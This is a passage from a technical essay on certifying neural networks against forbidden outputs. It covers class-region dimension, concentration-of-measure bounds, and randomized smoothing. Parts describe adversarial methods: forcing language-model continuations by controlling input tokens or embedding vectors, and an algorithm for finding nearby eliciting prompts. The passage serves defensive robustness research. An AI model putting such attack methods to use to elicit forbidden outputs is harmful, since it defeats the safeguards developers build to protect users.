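They propose that this explains adversarial examples, since a set that extends in nearly every direction should pass close to any image. If so, robust networks should have class regions of lower dimension. They compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from a public leaderboard that ranks them by *robust accuracy*, the share of test images still classified correctly after a strong attack that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. The dimension fell clearly as robust accuracy rose, and the same trend appeared on ImageNet. The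 most robust CIFAR-10 networks still had participation ratios of about 250, far above the 10 for natural images. People could recognize samples from only a few classes in the most robust networks. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the recognizable horses, dogs and deer came from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

The figure of 10 for natural images is uncertain, because Fort and colleagues also computed the participation ratio for individual CIFAR-10 classes and got about 260. If 260 were right, the most robust networks would already match natural images on this measure. The lower figure seems more likely, because natural images vary mostly in a few coarse patterns of light and colour, and because the two-nearest-neighbour estimate is also low. But both papers used the same dataset, so the gap between their results shows how much the participation ratio can depend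 on details of the calculation.

### The distance to an ellipsoid

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues modelled a class region as a filled ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in a D-dimensional space. They derived an approximate formula for the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid:

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. Each contributes 1/6, the expected squared difference between two random pixel values. The second term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid extends, and applies only if the image lies beyond its edge.

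Salvatore and colleagues drew the half-axes evenly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. For d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509, and the second is zero because √(20/6) is about 1.8, which is less than R. For d = 3,060, the first term is 2 and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, for a total of about 13. The expected squared distance between two random images is 512. A random image is therefore about as far from a low-dimensional ellipsoid as from another random image, but much closer to a high-dimensional one.

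Their simulation gave a distance of about 500 at the low end, as the formula predicts, but about 50 for an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, where the formula gives 11. The formula's value is too low there because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere of radius R. Some of the real half-axes are as short as 6, and a random image lies well outside the ellipsoid in those directions. Calculating the distance with the actual range of half-axes gives about 52, close to the simulated value.

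Even these distances are too large to explain adversarial examples. The largest change allowed under the 8/255 limit has an L2 length of 1.74, which gives a squared length of about 3.0. The formula's squared distance of 13 is more than four times that, and the simulation's 50 is about 17 times. In the model, adding dimensions to a set can bring it much closer, but the remaining distance depends on how large the set is in each direction. Even a ball with all 3,072 dimensions would have an expected squared distance of about 311 if its radius were 5.

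### Closeness or volume

Each of the ten class regions has a dimension of around 3,060, but on average each occupies at most a tenth of image space by volume. The ten class probabilities add up to 1, so no image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes at once, and the regions therefore do not overlap. With 1,000 classes and the threshold of 0.8 used for ImageNet, the average is at most a thousandth. Salvatore and colleagues describe the cat region, which has a dimension of 3,060, as filling nearly all of image space, but in terms of volume this cannot be true of every class.

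The sampling method may explain much of the high figure. Uniform noise varies independently in all 3,072 directions. If the search moves each noise image only slightly, the finished samples keep almost all of that variation, whatever the shape of the eliciting set. Suppose the set consisted of isolated points scattered so densely that every image had one within distance 1. It would have no volume and an ordinary dimension of zero, but if the search moved each noise image to its nearest point, the participation ratio of the results would still be close to 3,072.

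The measurements match this explanation closely. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that a limited number of samples lowers the participation ratio in a predictable way. When every coordinate is observed, N samples from a distribution with true ratio γ give roughly

1/PR = 1/N + 1/γ.

A million images of pure uniform noise would therefore score about 3,063 on CIFAR-10, almost exactly what the ordinary classifier's eliciting sets scored. At ImageNet size, the same number of noise images would score about 130,800, and the ordinary classifier scored just over 130,000. (The CLIP figure of 135,000 is slightly higher than the formula allows for a million samples, perhaps because that experiment used more.)

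Uniform noise also has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, in every direction. Salvatore and colleagues found that the variances for ordinary networks formed a narrow peak around 0.1, and that their samples had the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. If most of the variation came from the starting noise, a gibberish caption and a meaningful one would get the same dimension, which is consistent with the CLIP control.

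None of this shows that the eliciting sets have low dimension. Fort and colleagues began their searches from real images and also found dimensions close to the maximum. The participation ratio of 3,060 suggests that, for ordinary networks, almost any noise image is close to members of every class, but it adds little independent evidence about the sets' shape or volume.

Salvatore and colleagues measured that closeness by recording how far each search moved. The average squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and fell towards zero for the highest. These are upper bounds on the distance to the nearest member, since the search may not find it. When they started from natural images and aimed for the truck class, the distances were slightly shorter than from noise. The distances are the more useful result for a developer who wants a local certificate against a forbidden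 class, because they limit the possible certified radius however small the set's volume is. Isoperimetric inequalities, which give a minimum rate at which a set grows as nearby points are added, are another reason to expect such closeness. Volume needs a separate measurement, such as counting how many unaltered random images elicit the class.

The same problem affects the correlation between dimension and distance. A short search preserves the starting noise, which gives a high participation ratio, while a long search can erase that noise, so the two measurements would be correlated even if the sets' true dimensions were equal. Samples from the most robust networks have probably lost most of their starting noise, because their squared distance of 600 exceeds the 512 expected between two unrelated noise images. Their low participation ratios are therefore better evidence about the class regions,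 or at least about the parts that gradient ascent reaches.

Values in between are harder to interpret. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which measures dimension inside language models, notes that variance spread evenly over all directions pulls the participation ratio towards the full dimension of the space. If 20 of 3,072 directions have variance 1 and the rest have none, the ratio is 20. Adding 0.01 to the variance in every direction raises it to 124. A ratio of 250 could therefore describe a set that varies equally in 250 directions, or one that varies mainly in far fewer, with a little noise in all of them.

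The 0.9 threshold is also stricter for robust networks. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers often give their correct answers a probability of 95% or more, whereas robust ones typically give 60% to 70%. For a robust network, the eliciting set at 0.9 therefore excludes most real photographs of the class, and the search has to reach an unusually extreme region. This may explain some of the fall in dimension among robust networks. Setting each network's threshold at, say, its median confidence on real photographs would help determine whether it does.

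A network can also be moderately robust even when its class regions are high-dimensional. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43%, yet the participation ratios of its class regions ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks cannot become fully robust until their class regions are as low-dimensional as natural images. Their data fit this claim, but none of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce dimension, so robust training may change both robustness and dimension without one causing the other.

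### Why robustness goes with both higher and lower dimension

Fort and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion in 2022. They trained networks of 11 widths, with 15 random initializations each, and tested them on images with added Gaussian noise and on 15 other kinds of corruption. Networks with higher-dimensional class regions lost less accuracy. Class regions also had higher dimension in wider networks and in those trained on more data, and lower dimension in networks trained on shuffled labels.

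Robustness to random corruption and robustness to attacks depend on different properties of a class region. A random corruption pushes an image in a direction unrelated to the classifier, so the image keeps its class if the region around it extends far in most directions. An attacker picks the worst direction and succeeds if any other class is close. If every class region grows in dimension, random corruption may do less harm while attacks become easier.

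But this cannot be the whole explanation. Ford and colleagues calculated that, for a flat boundary, a lower error rate under noise puts the nearest error further away, so the two kinds of robustness increase together. Fort and colleagues tested noise partly because earlier work had found robustness to noise to be a useful predictor of robustness to attack.

The choice of networks probably matters too. The 2022 comparison covered ordinarily trained networks on natural images, whereas the 2026 comparison included many trained to resist attacks, with participation ratios from about 3,060 down to about 250. Better ordinary training could raise the dimension slightly while training against attacks lowers it a great deal. The two papers also used different estimators. One measured how many random directions a search needs when it can travel any distance, and the other measured the spread of samples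 that stopped as soon as they reached the class. Neither paper applied both estimators to the same networks, which would test whether the conflict is real.

Ensembles were the exception in the 2022 results. Averaging the probabilities from several independently trained networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension of the class regions. For small ensembles, the codimension d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. This makes sense because an image gets a high average probability only if most of the networks agree on it. A developer could use the same effect to make a forbidden output harder to elicit, but the reduction in dimension is modest compared with the 3,072 dimensions of the input space. If ten networks each had a codimension of 50 and the codimensions added up, the ensemble's eliciting set would still have more than 2,500 dimensions.

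### Token inputs

All these measurements concern images, whose pixel values can change gradually. For language models, Salvatore and colleagues only conjecture that any next token probably has exponentially many gibberish prompts that make the model predict it with high probability.

A counting argument proves a weaker version. Under greedy decoding, each of the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens leads to exactly one of 50,000 possible next tokens, so the average token is the output for about 10⁴⁶⁵ prompts. On average, requiring a particular output reduces the number of possible prompts as much as fixing one of their 100 tokens would. Some tokens could still have very few eliciting prompts or none, and the model may not give the token it outputs a high probability.

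The closest measurement is in Fort (2023), *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, which changed the first few tokens of an existing text to force a chosen continuation. On a model with 70 million parameters, a simple search needed to control about eight input tokens for each output token it forced. By the counting argument, about one should be enough if eliciting prompts were spread evenly, so either they are spread unevenly or the search missed many of them. Eight substitutions is still a small change to a long prompt, although it can completely change the meaning of a short one.

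Fort also attacked the vectors that the model computes from the tokens. These vectors, like pixels, can change gradually. For models with between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the number of output tokens an attacker could force grew in proportion to the number of input vectors the attacker controlled. Each forced token used up about 16 to 25 dimensions of those vectors. This is similar in kind to the codimension of fewer than 72 that Fort and colleagues found for image classes. Neither experiment limited the size of the change. In some cases, controlling a single vector was enough to force about 100 tokens. On the 70-million-parameter model, the first token's vector could still determine about eight tokens after roughly 1,000 intervening tokens.

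Fort proposes that attacks are easy when the attacker controls many more dimensions than it takes to specify the output. An image classifier has thousands of input dimensions and perhaps ten classes, so every class can border on every other. The number of possible text replies, however, grows exponentially with length. Once specifying a reply takes more dimensions than the attacker controls, most inputs may have no nearby input that elicits it. By this reasoning, one exact string of 1,000 tokens should be much harder to elicit than a single word. A forbidden output defined by its meaning lies somewhere in between, since the attacker can aim for whichever wording is easiest to elicit.

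Fort found that changing tokens and changing vectors were about equally effective per bit of information controlled, to within a factor of two. Vectors are more dangerous mainly because each carries far more bits. Some deployed systems accept vectors from outside. A model that reads images may insert vectors computed from an image among the text vectors, and some retrieval systems insert encoded documents in the same way. In such a system, the inputs that elicit the forbidden output include continuous ones even if that output is purely text, and a certificate that covers only typed prompts omits them.

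## Why even a rare eliciting set lies close to most inputs

A developer who cannot empty the eliciting set might make it extremely small, but it may still lie close to the inputs users supply. If inputs follow a normal distribution in many dimensions, even a set that random sampling would hit once in a billion tries lies close to most of them. The proof uses one of the isoperimetric inequalities mentioned earlier.

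### The Gaussian inequality

The oldest isoperimetric problem is to find the shape that encloses a given area with the shortest boundary, and the answer is a circle. The same fact can be stated in terms of *widening* a set by r, which means adding every point within distance r of it. Among all flat shapes with the same area, a disc gains the least area when widened by r.

For random inputs, probability takes the place of area. Suppose each coordinate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the eliciting set has measure ε. Widening the set by an L2 distance r gives it a measure of at least

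Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + r/σ).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. No set grows more slowly than a half-space of the same starting measure. A half-space of measure ε begins at distance −σΦ⁻¹(ε) from the centre, and widening it by r moves its flat boundary r closer to the centre, which gives the measure in the formula.

If the eliciting set has probability ε = 10⁻⁹, Φ⁻¹(ε) is about −6. At least half of all inputs lie within 6σ of the set, and at least 99% lie within 8.3σ. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a typical random input of that size has a length of 388σ. For at least half of these inputs, a change of about 1.5% of that length is enough to reach the set.

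The number of dimensions does not appear in the inequality, but it matters because typical inputs get longer as dimensions are added, while the distance to the set need not increase. In three dimensions, a typical input has a length of only about 1.7σ, so a set that begins 6σ from the centre is far away by comparison.

Solving the formula for ε shows how rare the output must be before a given radius can be safe. ε can be at most Φ(−r/σ) if half of all inputs are to lie further than r from the set, and at most Φ(−2.33 − r/σ) if 99% are. The last column below uses the earlier rule that n clean trials support a limit of about 3/n.

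| Radius | Largest ε if half of inputs are safe | Largest ε if 99% are safe | Clean trials to support the 99% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | about 7,000 |
| 3σ | 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | about 60 million |
| 6σ | 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10σ | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻³⁵ | about 10³⁵ |

A radius that meets these limits can still be unsafe, because the limits describe the best case, a half-space. The thin parallel slabs described earlier also had a measure of 10⁻⁹, but a typical input was only a quarter of a unit away from one. So sampling can show that a radius is unsafe for many inputs, but no number of clean trials can show that it is safe.

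### Noise around a real image

Nobody knows the exact distribution of natural images, but if a developer adds Gaussian noise to an image, the distribution of the noisy copies is known exactly, and the inequality applies to them for any classifier. Ford and colleagues used this to test five networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked every copy, and recorded the median distance to the nearest error they could find. For all five networks, this distance was already close to the largest that the inequality allows at the network's error rate. Training against attacks increased the distance on CIFAR-10, but mainly by reducing errors on noisy images.

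The inequality applies to a typical noisy copy, not the clean image, which can be much farther from the nearest error. Suppose σ is 0.1 and a CIFAR-10 classifier errs exactly when an input is more than 5.71 from the clean image. About 1% of noisy copies are errors, and a typical copy is less than 0.2 from one. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, compared with the 0.23 calculated earlier for a flat boundary.

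For clean images, the link between noise and attacks is an empirical finding. Ford and colleagues compared the noise level at which a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image with the distance from the clean image to the nearest error they found. For most test images, the relationship between the two was close to what a flat boundary predicts. In one example, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph (σ = 0.08) were classified as "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest "miniature poodle" would be at a distance of 0.25, and an attack found one at 0.19. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024.

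The flat-boundary prediction has exceptions, which matter for certification. The CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks had errors further from clean images than predicted. On MNIST, a network trained the same way resisted small changes very well but classified only 78% of images correctly under noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes but does not help with large ones.

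Reducing errors in noise enough to guarantee a large radius looks very difficult. For the median noisy copy at σ = 0.6 to be a distance of more than 5 from the nearest error, the formula requires an error rate below 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy images with σ = 0.15 still misclassified 22.5% of test images at that noise level, though it made almost no mistakes on its noisy training images.

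### Spheres and cubes

Similar inequalities hold for other distributions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved one for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in D dimensions. If the eliciting set covers a share ε of the sphere, the average distance from an input to the set is at most about −Φ⁻¹(ε)/√D. For a given ε, this average is largest when the set is a *cap*, the part of the sphere that a flat cut slices off.

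They tested this on an artificial task with 500 dimensions, in which a network had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3. After training on 50 million points, one network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved only along the spheres still found mistakes, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

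A simpler network shows how a model can escape the bound. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, and it made no errors if all of them lay between 0.59 and 1. When it was trained on a million points, 325 coefficients fell outside that range, though Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. When it was trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points, all 500 fell within the range. Its error set was then empty, so the isoperimetric inequality did not constrain it. Reading the coefficients distinguishes these two networks, which no feasible amount of random testing could do.

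Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved that a set occupying a share ε of the cube's volume occupies at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + √(2π) r)

after widening by an L2 distance r. One can derive this from the Gaussian inequality. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a standard normal input produces a uniform point in the cube, and this never stretches a distance by more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The cube therefore behaves at worst like a normal distribution with σ = 0.4. If ε is 10⁻⁹, half of all possible images lie within 2.4 of the set. Two random images with 150,528 values are about 158 apart.

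Real images are not uniform noise, so Shafahi and colleagues allow each class its own distribution, as long as its density never exceeds U times the uniform density. Suppose the classifier assigns a class to at most half the cube. A random image from that class is then misclassified, or lies within r of an image that receives another class, with probability at least

1 − U exp(−πr²)/(2πr).

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, an error that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects using the theorem's own proof. With U = 1 and r = 1, the probability is above 99%. A similar result holds for changes to only a few values. With U = 1, at least 99% of a class in CIFAR-10's space is either already misclassified or can be moved to another class by changing at most 128 of the 3,072 values.

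The theorem is much weaker for L-infinity distance. The formula for widening stays the same, but r is now only the usual 8/255, so the theorem guarantees only that a set with 5% of the volume grows to 5.9%. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets do grow almost this slowly. For example, the set of images in which one particular pixel value is below 0.05 grows only to 8.1%, because that value can change by at most 8/255.

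They also list ways around the theorem, such as letting the classifier answer "don't know" so that the named classes fill only a small part of the cube. An attacker can still push images into "don't know", which makes the classifier less useful. This is acceptable to a developer who only wants to suppress one output, but the forbidden class can be far from typical inputs only if its measure is as tiny as those in the table above.

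*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) gave a general version that doesn't require identifying the slowest-growing shape. It applies to any distribution with *concentration of measure*, meaning that widening any set with at least half the measure by a small distance makes it cover almost everything. Suppose widening such a set by b always leaves less than ε outside. Then widening any eliciting set of measure ε by b must make it cover more than half the measure. Otherwise, the inputs still outside would have at least half the measure, and widening those by b would leave less than ε uncovered. Some of the eliciting set would then be within b of those inputs, which is impossible because they are all more than b away from it.

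### Strings of tokens

This approach also works for text, with distance measured in substitutions, if the tokens are drawn independently, though not necessarily from the same distribution. Mahloujifar and colleagues use McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of many independent inputs can stray from its average. For a prompt x of n tokens, let d(x) be the smallest number of substitutions that turns x into an eliciting prompt, and let a be the average of d(x).

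1. Changing one token changes d(x) by at most 1.
2. For any function with this property, McDiarmid's inequality puts the probability of falling b or more below the average at no more than exp(−2b²/n).
3. Eliciting prompts have d(x) = 0, which is a below the average, and they have measure ε. So ε is at most exp(−2a²/n).
4. Solving for a gives a ≤ √(n ln(1/ε)/2).

For 1,000 tokens and ε = 10⁻⁹, the average distance from a string to the eliciting set is at most 102 substitutions. The median may be slightly higher, but McDiarmid's inequality limits the excess to about 19. At least half of all strings therefore lie within 120 substitutions of the set, so a certificate that covers 120 substitutions can hold for at most half of all strings.

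The bound is nearly as good as possible. Suppose a model gives the forbidden output whenever at least 595 of the 1,000 tokens come from one particular half of the vocabulary. If each random token is equally likely to come from either half, this happens about once in a billion prompts, and a typical prompt needs 95 substitutions. This rule is the text equivalent of a half-space. Other rules can be far easier to trigger, as in the earlier example, where a single token was enough.

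The bound on the average distance to an eliciting input grows with √n, so it is a smaller fraction of a longer prompt. At the same ε, the average distance is at most 32 substitutions for a 100-token prompt, about a third of its tokens, and at most 1,018 for a 100,000-token prompt, about 1%. For a ten-token prompt, the bound exceeds the prompt's length and is therefore uninformative.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, gave an algorithm that finds a nearby eliciting prompt using only random samples and the ability to test whether a given input is in the eliciting set. It goes through the coordinates in order and changes one when doing so sufficiently raises the chance that a random continuation will land in the set. The number of changes matches the existence bound up to a constant factor, and the running time is polynomial in n and 1/ε.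 The algorithm is little threat at ε = 10⁻⁹, since even one random hit takes about a billion tries, but it rules out relying on computational difficulty when the output is only moderately rare. Etesami and colleagues also prove that any efficient method of this general kind must test some inputs far from the starting prompt, so trying only random variations near it doesn't work.

The weak point of this argument is the assumption that tokens are independent. Independent draws almost always produce gibberish, and all the prompts people actually type together have almost no probability under such a distribution, so a statement about half of all strings may not cover a single real prompt. The nearby eliciting string may also be gibberish even when the starting prompt is not.

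Dependence between tokens can also destroy the concentration. For example, half of a chatbot's prompts might be in English and half in Japanese, each 1,000 tokens long, with no tokens shared between the two languages. The Japanese prompts have measure one half, but widening that set to include every prompt within 999 substitutions adds no English prompts. If only Japanese prompts elicit the forbidden output, every English prompt is 1,000 substitutions, the maximum distance, from any prompt that elicits it.

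Etesami and colleagues give a version for sequences in which each item depends on the earlier ones, but it uses a different notion of closeness. The attacker may overwrite some items as the sequence is generated, and the process then draws every later item afresh, given what came before. A number of overwrites proportional to √n is again enough. But changing the first word from English to Japanese would also change every word after it, so the final prompt may have almost nothing in common with the original. The result shows how easily someone can steer a random process, but it doesn't limit a certificate for small edits to a finished prompt.

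### Testing the assumption on real images

Researchers can test how strongly real image data concentrate. The inequality depends on the slowest-growing set of a given measure, so they look for a set that contains, say, 5% of images and gains as few others as possible when widened. Finding one that grows slowly proves that not every set of that measure has to grow fast.

Gilmer and colleagues had already found such a set for the MNIST digits. They used a flat boundary to cut off a half-space along the direction in which the images vary most. It contained 1% of the images, and the average image was 6.59 away from it in L2 distance. An ordinary network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average image was only 1.3 away from an error. A half-space cut off along a direction in which the images hardly vary contained only 0.01% of them, but the average image was just 0.084 away from it.

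Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. With a finite sample, one can always draw a contorted set that seems to grow slowly because it weaves between the sampled images. They therefore searched only among simple sets, such as everything outside a limited number of boxes, and proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the numbers of boxes and images increase together. On CIFAR-10 they found a set that contained 5.9% of test images, and 18.1% after being widened by 8/255 in L-infinity distance.

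They also compared their sets with a leading robust network of the time, which misclassified 12.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 53% under attack. One of their sets, with a measure of 14.2%, grew to only 29.2%. On MNIST the gap was much smaller, with 8.3% for the set and 10.7% for the network, which suggested that the network was already close to the limit.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) dispelled that impression in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They searched among half-spaces instead and found sets that grow far more slowly when widened. The table gives the share of test images in each set before and after widening.

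| Data and L-infinity distance | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.2% → 7.2% | 1.3% → 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.9% → 18.1% | 5.2% → 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.3% → 28.8% | 5.2% → 7.3% |

Prescott and colleagues tested their method on artificial normal data with 784 dimensions, for which theory gives the correct answer. Widening a set with half the measure by one standard deviation in every coordinate should raise its measure to 84.13%, and they estimated 84.18%. The 2019 method found no set that stayed below 100% after this widening.

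They also extended the Gaussian inequality to distributions that are wider in some directions than in others, which helps explain the result. For L2 distance, σ becomes the standard deviation in the widest direction. Photographs vary mostly in a few coarse patterns, so a half-space whose boundary cuts across one of these patterns can be far from most photographs, even in a space with thousands of dimensions.

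The tests used sets with a measure of 1% or more, but the conclusion also applies to rarer outputs, because any smaller set inside the CIFAR-10 half-space also grows to at most 6.3% when widened by 8/255. So, as far as these tests can show, the distribution of real images allows a classifier for which about 94% of those images are at least 8/255 from any input that elicits the forbidden output. Prescott and colleagues add that training may never find such a classifier.

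This reading of the inequality's role seems right to me, with one adjustment for noise. When a certificate relies on added normal noise, the inequality is exact and the limits in the first table apply to the noisy copies. When a certificate concerns real images directly, concentration doesn't explain why current networks fail so often, and it is no reason to think they must fail.

### What happens at higher resolution

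CIFAR-10 and MNIST images are tiny, so concentration might still matter for larger ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this with photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They reduced each image to several sizes, which changed the number of input dimensions but kept the content the same.

They first estimated how much of the cube each class occupies. For every class, they generated at least 30,000 variants of its images by flipping, cropping and similar changes. They then computed the volume of the smallest box that contains these variants and is aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. They write this volume as exp(−λD). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the volume fell from about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰.

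The cube theorem is useless at such volumes. A class confined to so small a volume has a density of at least exp(λD) times the uniform one, and this U outweighs the other factor unless the squared change per pixel value exceeds roughly λ/π. Even at the smallest size, that threshold is about 0.25, more than the 1/6 expected between two images of pure noise. Successful attacks typically needed only 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. The volume estimates are probably too low, since many of the variants came from the same few hundred originals and unseen images may fall outside the box, but they would have to be too low by thousands of orders of magnitude for the theorem to be useful.

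Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 16 networks for each image size, including some with defences, and measured the mean squared change per pixel value at which 90% of attacks succeeded. For one network trained against attacks on the seed images, this change fell by a factor of 30, from 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 by 64 pixels to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 by 400.

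Whether that counts as "easier" depends on which distance is used. An L2 distance adds up the changes over all values, and the larger images have 39 times as many. For the same network, the L2 distance rose only from about 2.9 to 3.2. The ceiling on a certified L2 radius would therefore be about the same at both sizes, but the same radius would protect against a much fainter change in the larger image.

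Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also compared attacks that aim for any wrong class with attacks that aim for a chosen one. Eliciting a forbidden output requires the second kind. Those attacks needed only slightly larger changes, and the gap shrank as resolution rose. Similarly, the Gaussian inequality implies that if the forbidden class has a measure of one in a thousand, half of all inputs lie within 3.1σ of it. This distance stays the same as the number of dimensions increases, while the length of a typical input grows.

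The cause of the trend is unclear. Shafahi and colleagues had shown that extra pixels alone don't change what the best classifier can achieve. If each pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a block of b by b identical pixels, every L2 distance grows by a factor of b and the change per pixel stays the same. They also found that CIFAR-10 networks are much easier to fool than networks for MNIST digits enlarged to almost the same number of dimensions, and they attributed this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images. High-resolution photographs contain fine detail that duplicated pixels lack, and attacks may exploit it. But networks may also handle large inputs badly, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

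## Randomized smoothing and its limits in high dimension

When a developer can't keep eliciting inputs away from ordinary ones, they can change the system to reduce the effect of those nearby inputs. *Randomized smoothing* runs the model on many randomly perturbed copies of the input and returns the most common answer. A single eliciting image next to a photograph has almost no effect, because hardly any copies land on it. Whatever the model's design, the share of copies that elicit the forbidden output also determines a certified radius, the distance within which no change to the input can make the smoothed system return that output.

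### From noisy copies to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard procedure for images:

1. Make 100 copies of the image, adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Take the model's most common answer as the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 fresh copies and count how many receive the candidate.
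3. Convert the count into a lower bound p on the candidate's true probability under the noise, using a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound with α = 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate with a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The fresh copies in step 2 prevent the choice of candidate from biasing the count. A developer who wants to rule out one particular output already knows what to count, so they can skip step 1.

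Let q be the probability that a noisy copy of the image elicits the forbidden output, and suppose the system returns this output only if that probability is above one half. If an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance r, the noise moves with it, and the probability rises to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ).

The worst case is again a half-space. The bound stays below one half for every r smaller than σΦ⁻¹(1 − q), so the smoothed system does not produce the forbidden output within that distance. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no method can certify a larger radius if its only information about the model is how often each answer occurs under the noise.

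The table gives the radius for σ = 0.5. The last column gives the number of copies needed to establish, at α = 0.001, that q is at most the stated value if none of the copies elicits the output.

| q | Certified radius | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.55 | 6,905 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 66 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 |

A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 can change one colour value from black to white, 100 values by 25 steps each on the 256-step scale, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

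The radii in the table depend on the rule that the forbidden output needs more than half of the copies. Suppose the forbidden class gets 40% and six other classes get 10% each. A system that returns the most common class would return the forbidden one on the unaltered image, although the table gives a radius of 0.13. To certify that system, the developer must show that some permitted class stays more common than the forbidden one. If that permitted class has probability p, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). For p = 0.5 and q = 0.001, this is 0.77, half the figure in the table.

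### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Smoothing can remove an output that the original model gives on the image itself. Suppose the inputs that elicit the output form a slab 0.01 thick, with the image in the middle. At σ = 0.5, only about 0.8% of the noisy copies land in the slab, so the smoothed system withholds the forbidden output. It still does so if an attacker moves the image by up to 1.2.

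For the panda photograph mentioned earlier, if the true rate of "miniature poodle" answers among its noisy copies is 0.1%, a smoothed version of the network would not give that answer for any image within a distance of 0.25 of the photograph. This includes the altered image that the attack found.

If the eliciting set consists of many scattered pieces, the certificate depends only on their total measure under the noise, which is at most the sum of their separate measures. Fifty slabs that each contain 0.8% of the noisy copies contain at most 40% together, which still allows a certified radius of 0.13. Sixty-three such slabs could contain more than half, and then the developer could no longer rule out the forbidden output even on the original image.

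Suppose the inputs that elicit the forbidden output fill parallel slabs whose centers are one unit apart. If each slab is 0.3 thick, about 30% of the noisy copies fall inside the slabs wherever the image is, so the smoothed system never gives the forbidden output. If each is 0.6 thick, about 60% fall inside, and the smoothed system always gives it. The same formula then certifies the output's *presence* within a distance of 0.13. Both sets extend in all 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10's input space, so high dimension does not determine whether smoothing works. The developer needs to know what share of the space around the input the set fills.

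The slabs also show how conservative the certificate is. With the thinner slabs, no change to the image could bring out the forbidden output, but a count of 30% certifies a radius of only 0.26. The radius is this small because the same count could come from a half-space that an attacker could reach by moving a little further.

Smoothing does not help if the boundary is flat. A half-space that begins at distance d from the image contains a fraction Φ(−d/σ) of the noise, and the certified radius is exactly d. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear classifier leaves it unchanged. Since Ford and colleagues found that many networks behave roughly as if their boundaries were flat, smoothing alone may add little protection. Much of the benefit comes from training the network on noisy images, which moves the boundary.

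Averaging can also remove outputs that the developer wants to keep. Suppose a model gives one answer to a CIFAR-10 image and everything within a distance of 5, and other answers beyond that. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 27.7, so practically every noisy copy of the image falls outside that region, and the smoothed system no longer gives the original answer even for the image itself. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, prove that bounded class regions shrink and eventually vanish in this way as σ grows.

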